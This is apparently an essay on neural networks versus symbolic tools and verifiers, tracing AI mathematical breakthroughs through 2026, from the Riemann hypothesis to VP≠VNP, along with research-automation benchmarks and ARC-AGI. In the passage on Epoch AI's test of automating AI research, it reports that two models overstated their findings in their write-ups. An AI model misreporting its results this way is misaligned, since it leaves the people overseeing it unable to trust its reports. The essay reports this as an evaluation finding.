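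GPT-4's results show that a verifier helps less when the model's plans are far from valid. On ordinary Blocksworld, the model often came close enough for the verifier's comments to lead it to a valid plan, but it rarely did on the disguised version, so the comments helped much less there.

One can also remove the network and keep the conventional program, as DeepMind did with the first AlphaGeometry. In that system, a hand-written reasoning engine works out everything that follows from a diagram, and a network suggests extra points and lines to draw. The engine alone solved 14 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems, compared with 18 when human-written rules added the points and lines and 25 when the network did. The engine alone thus solved more than half as many problems as the full system, and it contained a good deal of human knowledge about geometry.

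Models have tended to become less dependent on tools for a given task. Later models solved small Blocksworld problems, and then much larger ones, without a verifier. Developers have kept the tools but now use them for harder work.

### Who deserves the credit?

In July 2025 Gary Marcus argued that o3 and Grok 4 had accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI, the combination of neural networks with symbol-manipulating programs that he has recommended for decades. He pointed out that the models do much better with a code interpreter, which is a classical symbolic system. Kambhampati makes a related proposal, in which a language model generates plausible plans and outside verifiers check them for faults until one passes. On his view, the verifiers are what guarantee that the plan is correct.

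The usual reply is that the network learned when and how to use the tool. Nobody wrote rules for which competition problems o3 should solve with a program, or for what the program should be. People also use paper and computers, and we still credit a bridge's design to the engineer who used a calculator.

The reply is right that the ideas come from the neural network. Python can solve a competition problem only when given a program for it, and Lean checks proof steps but doesn't suggest them. Both are general tools, whereas AlphaGeometry's engine and Stockfish each contain knowledge about one subject.

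A score achieved with tools is good evidence that the system can solve larger problems, but Marcus is right that it doesn't show that the network has learned to. When a model writes a loop and a computer runs it a million times, the interpreter guarantees that the last repetition is as accurate as the first. The network may still be unable to do that calculation itself, as Koplow and colleagues found when models without tools lost track of long formulas.

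It is also unclear what would follow if Marcus were right. Few supporters of scaling ever claimed that networks would do without tools such as calculators, and Sutton endorsed search as well as learning. The strong scaling hypothesis of 2020, that bigger networks and more varied data would be enough, is harder to defend, because developers have since added training by reward and many practice environments. But these are old ideas applied at large scale, and whether they count as a fundamentally new method is partly a matter of judgment.

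### Russell's forecast

In 2022 Russell thought it likely that within ten years the field would move away from end-to-end deep learning, in which one network learns everything from raw input to final output. It would return to systems built from separate parts with well-defined meanings, based on logic and probability theory. Neural networks would still be crucial for connecting these systems to raw perceptual data.

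Besides the limits of circuits, his reasons included the unreliability of deep learning and the chance that it would contribute to the failure of a flagship project, such as self-driving cars. He also thought that learning from few examples requires prior knowledge, and that being able to improve a system by telling it things, instead of training it on more data, would be a great advantage.

The description of Russell's AI2050 research project uses LIGO, the observatory that detects gravitational waves, as an example. To invent LIGO, an AI system must know physics, and it can't learn physics by looking at billions of such observatories. Russell proposed to build systems that have this knowledge with probabilistic programming, in which a program states what is likely to cause what and general algorithms draw the conclusions. The description calls this an "alternative bet" to deep learning.

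Four years later, the swing Russell described hasn't happened. The leading models are still large neural networks trained on text and then by reward, and none is known to be built around a probabilistic program. Waymo's self-driving project, his example of the modular approach, has grown. In December 2025 Waymo described a system between that approach and a pure neural network. Its main model can be trained end to end, but it also produces explicit descriptions of objects and roads that engineers can check.

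Russell expected logic to do the reasoning and networks to handle perception. Current mathematical work also combines the two, but the roles are nearly reversed, with the network doing the reasoning and a logical system checking it. Language models also offer the advantage of supplying knowledge, but in a different way, since anyone can now put new facts or instructions in the prompt.

The forecast has six years left, but so far its strict form is wrong. A looser reading holds up better. Russell said that well-defined representations need not be hand-made, because a system can learn them from data, as science did. A network that writes a working program or a Lean proof has produced such a representation. But Russell's own group has also published evidence for the other side. A study by Jenner and colleagues, which he co-wrote, found learned look-ahead in a chess network that answers in a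 single pass.

In the same essay he called it "overly optimistic" to think that more data and computing power would be enough. He said breakthroughs were needed in areas including decisions over long periods and the cumulative use of knowledge in learning. The mathematics of 2026 is relevant to both areas.

### The mathematics of 2026

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks of points and lines that had been open for over 50 years. The proof made it hard to maintain, as sceptics had for some years, that language models did well only on problems resembling ones in their training data. Howlett (2026), in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, reports that the proof was surprisingly short and that the prompt included an instruction not to give up.

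In September an internal OpenAI system solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports its proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time from a smooth start. OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to formalize the proof in Lean, according to a passage quoted in Willison's post of the same name (2026). Since the formal version came afterwards, Lean's proof checking probably didn't guide most of the search.

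The independence of this result is disputed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked on the problem for almost a year with help from AI models. OpenAI began its attempt after hearing rumours of a solution. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on drafts that the pair had put into an OpenAI product. He was told that it had not looked up user data, but he says he got no answer about training.

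#### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 more problems, out of about 4,000 it had given its model, according to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026). OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

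A success rate of about 9% is extraordinary for open research problems, but the model still failed on about nine out of ten. Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release, when only 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof and OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. They add that such repairs are normal in advanced mathematics, and that only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which are often easier to find by trying many cases.

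OpenAI published prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't tell what the model had available for the rest. An earlier experiment, reported in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), found that a simple loop of a network and a verifier could solve the same problems as a more complicated system. The best agent, which used the complicated design, solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars each. A basic agent, in which a language model writes a proof, Lean checks it and the model tries again, solved the same nine but cost more on the hardest.

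#### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous result came on 20 November, when Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that ordinary written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge published only the Lean code. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) points out that the code's 17 million lines are probably more than people had ever written in Lean.

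*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities that maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof a day later. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that it proves Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted earlier. Several independent programs then checked every step. Two of those programs come with a mathematical proof that they can't accept a false argument.

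Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes a note in which Alpöge describes his own contribution. He writes that he chose to combine two ideas that had worked in a much simpler setting and found the right setting in which to try them. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. He credits Claude with several key suggestions, including how long a particular chain of constructions had to be. His timeline starts with an OpenAI announcement on 6 October and ends on 16 November, so a newly published technique from one company's model may have helped another company's model within six weeks.

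Mowshowitz also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who considers this result special because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the test. With the earlier results, people could reasonably suspect that AI had solved famous problems that happened to be easy for it. The test allows a human partner, so the proof doesn't establish that Claude could have managed it alone.

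#### Circuits, corners and linear programs

Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For the table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables, both combine products of one number from each row and column, and only the signs differ. The proofs show that small circuits of additions and multiplications, which can compute the determinant, cannot compute the permanent.

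Aaronson explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that, in Anthropic's proof, a circuit for an n × n table needs at least about exp((log n)^(4/3)) operations, ignoring a constant in the exponent. This eventually exceeds every fixed power of n but is far below the roughly 2ⁿ operations that the best known method uses. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker. Both proofs have Lean versions, and Aaronson thinks they use similar techniques. Anthropic credits an internal research model, according to Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026).

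Aaronson also mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Most theorists had believed this hypothesis, which says that one of the standard NP-hard problems, satisfying a list of conditions with three variables each, takes exponential time in the worst case. Its refutation makes "NP-hard" a less reliable sign that the time needed to solve a problem grows exponentially with its size. P versus NP remains open, and Aaronson puts the chance that P ≠ NP at 96%.

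On 24 November OpenAI released solutions to two problems in linear programming, which Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two big open problems in optimization. Linear programming is the task of finding the best plan when the goal and every limit are weighted sums, such as finding the cheapest diet that provides enough of each nutrient. The possible plans form a many-sided shape, and the classic simplex method moves along its edges from corner to corner. OpenAI's model disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that there is always a short route, with a number of edges no greater than a fixed power of the number of sides.

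Huiberts hadn't read the proof but accepted it because of its Lean certificate. She expects little practical effect, since the smallest counterexample seems to have about 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions and real simplex programs use tricks that the conjecture doesn't cover. The other result is an algorithm of a kind researchers had sought for decades, in which the number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the input numbers have. According to Faisal's *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (2026), OpenAI hasn't disclosed the prompt, the computing time or the amount of human steering.

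Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song were more open about a smaller result they published the same week, a faster way to find the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. They wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas, and that they had checked and simplified the argument. Aaronson's wife, the theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had once spent about two years on that problem.

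Together these results refute the claim that networks of this kind can't do long, original reasoning. No solved example of the Riemann hypothesis existed for Claude to learn from. The results also count against the idea that a network must see many full-size examples of a problem before it can handle one. But they all come from a subject where a program can check a finished answer with near certainty.

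### Work that is hard to check

Williams suggests that the ability to prove such theorems may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. In that case models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still have trouble planning a wedding.

The October release contains a small example of the difference, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, on which Moshkovitz had worked for much of her career. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that the proof has a Lean certificate, but that Moshkovitz found the paper so badly written that she needed AI to help her read it. The citations were often irrelevant, and the paper didn't explain why it could use earlier work despite known obstacles. A proof checker doesn't measure clarity, so training mainly against one would have done little to teach a model to write clearly.

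AI research is a more important test. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. With thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but still didn't fully solve the task.

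The models failed even though their answers could be checked by running an experiment to measure how well a training method works. But each check takes far more time and computation than running Lean, and a disappointing result doesn't show which step was wrong. So even when feedback is objective, work can be hard for these systems because the feedback is slow and takes a lot of computation to get.

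In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had studied the questions rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but in both cases the agents completed the work that a program can test and failed at the work that an expert had to judge.

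Jaffe and Sherburn found nearly the opposite in *TasteVal* (October 2026). To isolate scientific judgement, they had a fixed coding agent run the experiments, while a model or a person designed them and drew conclusions. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt by any of 24 experts. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

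These findings may be compatible. Opus 5.5 is newer than the models Kirgis and colleagues tested, and choosing the next experiment towards a measurable goal is easier to score than judging whether finished research is good. TasteVal is good evidence that models can learn to choose experiments when the goal is measurable, but weaker evidence about research where nobody has agreed what to measure.

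Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A large gap is plausible, given the recent result on the Riemann hypothesis. It is less certain that the gap is growing, because the two kinds of tasks have no common scale. Models are also improving quickly at some open-ended tasks, according to TasteVal and METR's tests of evaluation design. A gap in usefulness could still widen if models improve faster at verifiable tasks.

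### New puzzles from a few examples

None of these tests measures how much a system can learn from a handful of examples, which is where people have the clearest advantage. François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to measure this. Each puzzle typically shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising old ones shouldn't help much.

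An early version of o3 scored 75.7% on the first set in December 2024, and 87.5% with about 170 times as much computation. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025, and the released version of o3 solved only about 3% of it. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% on this harder set.

Outside help also makes a large difference on ARC-AGI-2. Gemini 3 Pro alone solved 31% of the puzzles. The company Poetiq raised the score to 54% by wrapping the model in a program that has it propose a solution, test it on the example pairs and revise it. The example pairs act as a partial verifier, since any rule that fails on them must be wrong. The program also raised the cost from under a dollar to about $30 a puzzle.

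In 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau trained a network with only 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises its own draft answer. It scored about 45% on the first set and 8% on the second, ahead of many language models thousands of times its size. It had trained on many altered copies of the puzzles, including the example pairs from the test puzzles, so it didn't learn each rule from three examples as a person does. But on this narrow task, a suitable inductive bias helped more than a great deal of scale.

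ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small interactive games that come without instructions. Players have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning by experimenting. People could solve every game, while the leading models of the time scored below 1%. The scoring heavily penalises wasted moves, so the models may have won more than 1% of the games. The score also dates from launch day, and on ARC-AGI-2 models went from 3% to over 80% in less than a year.
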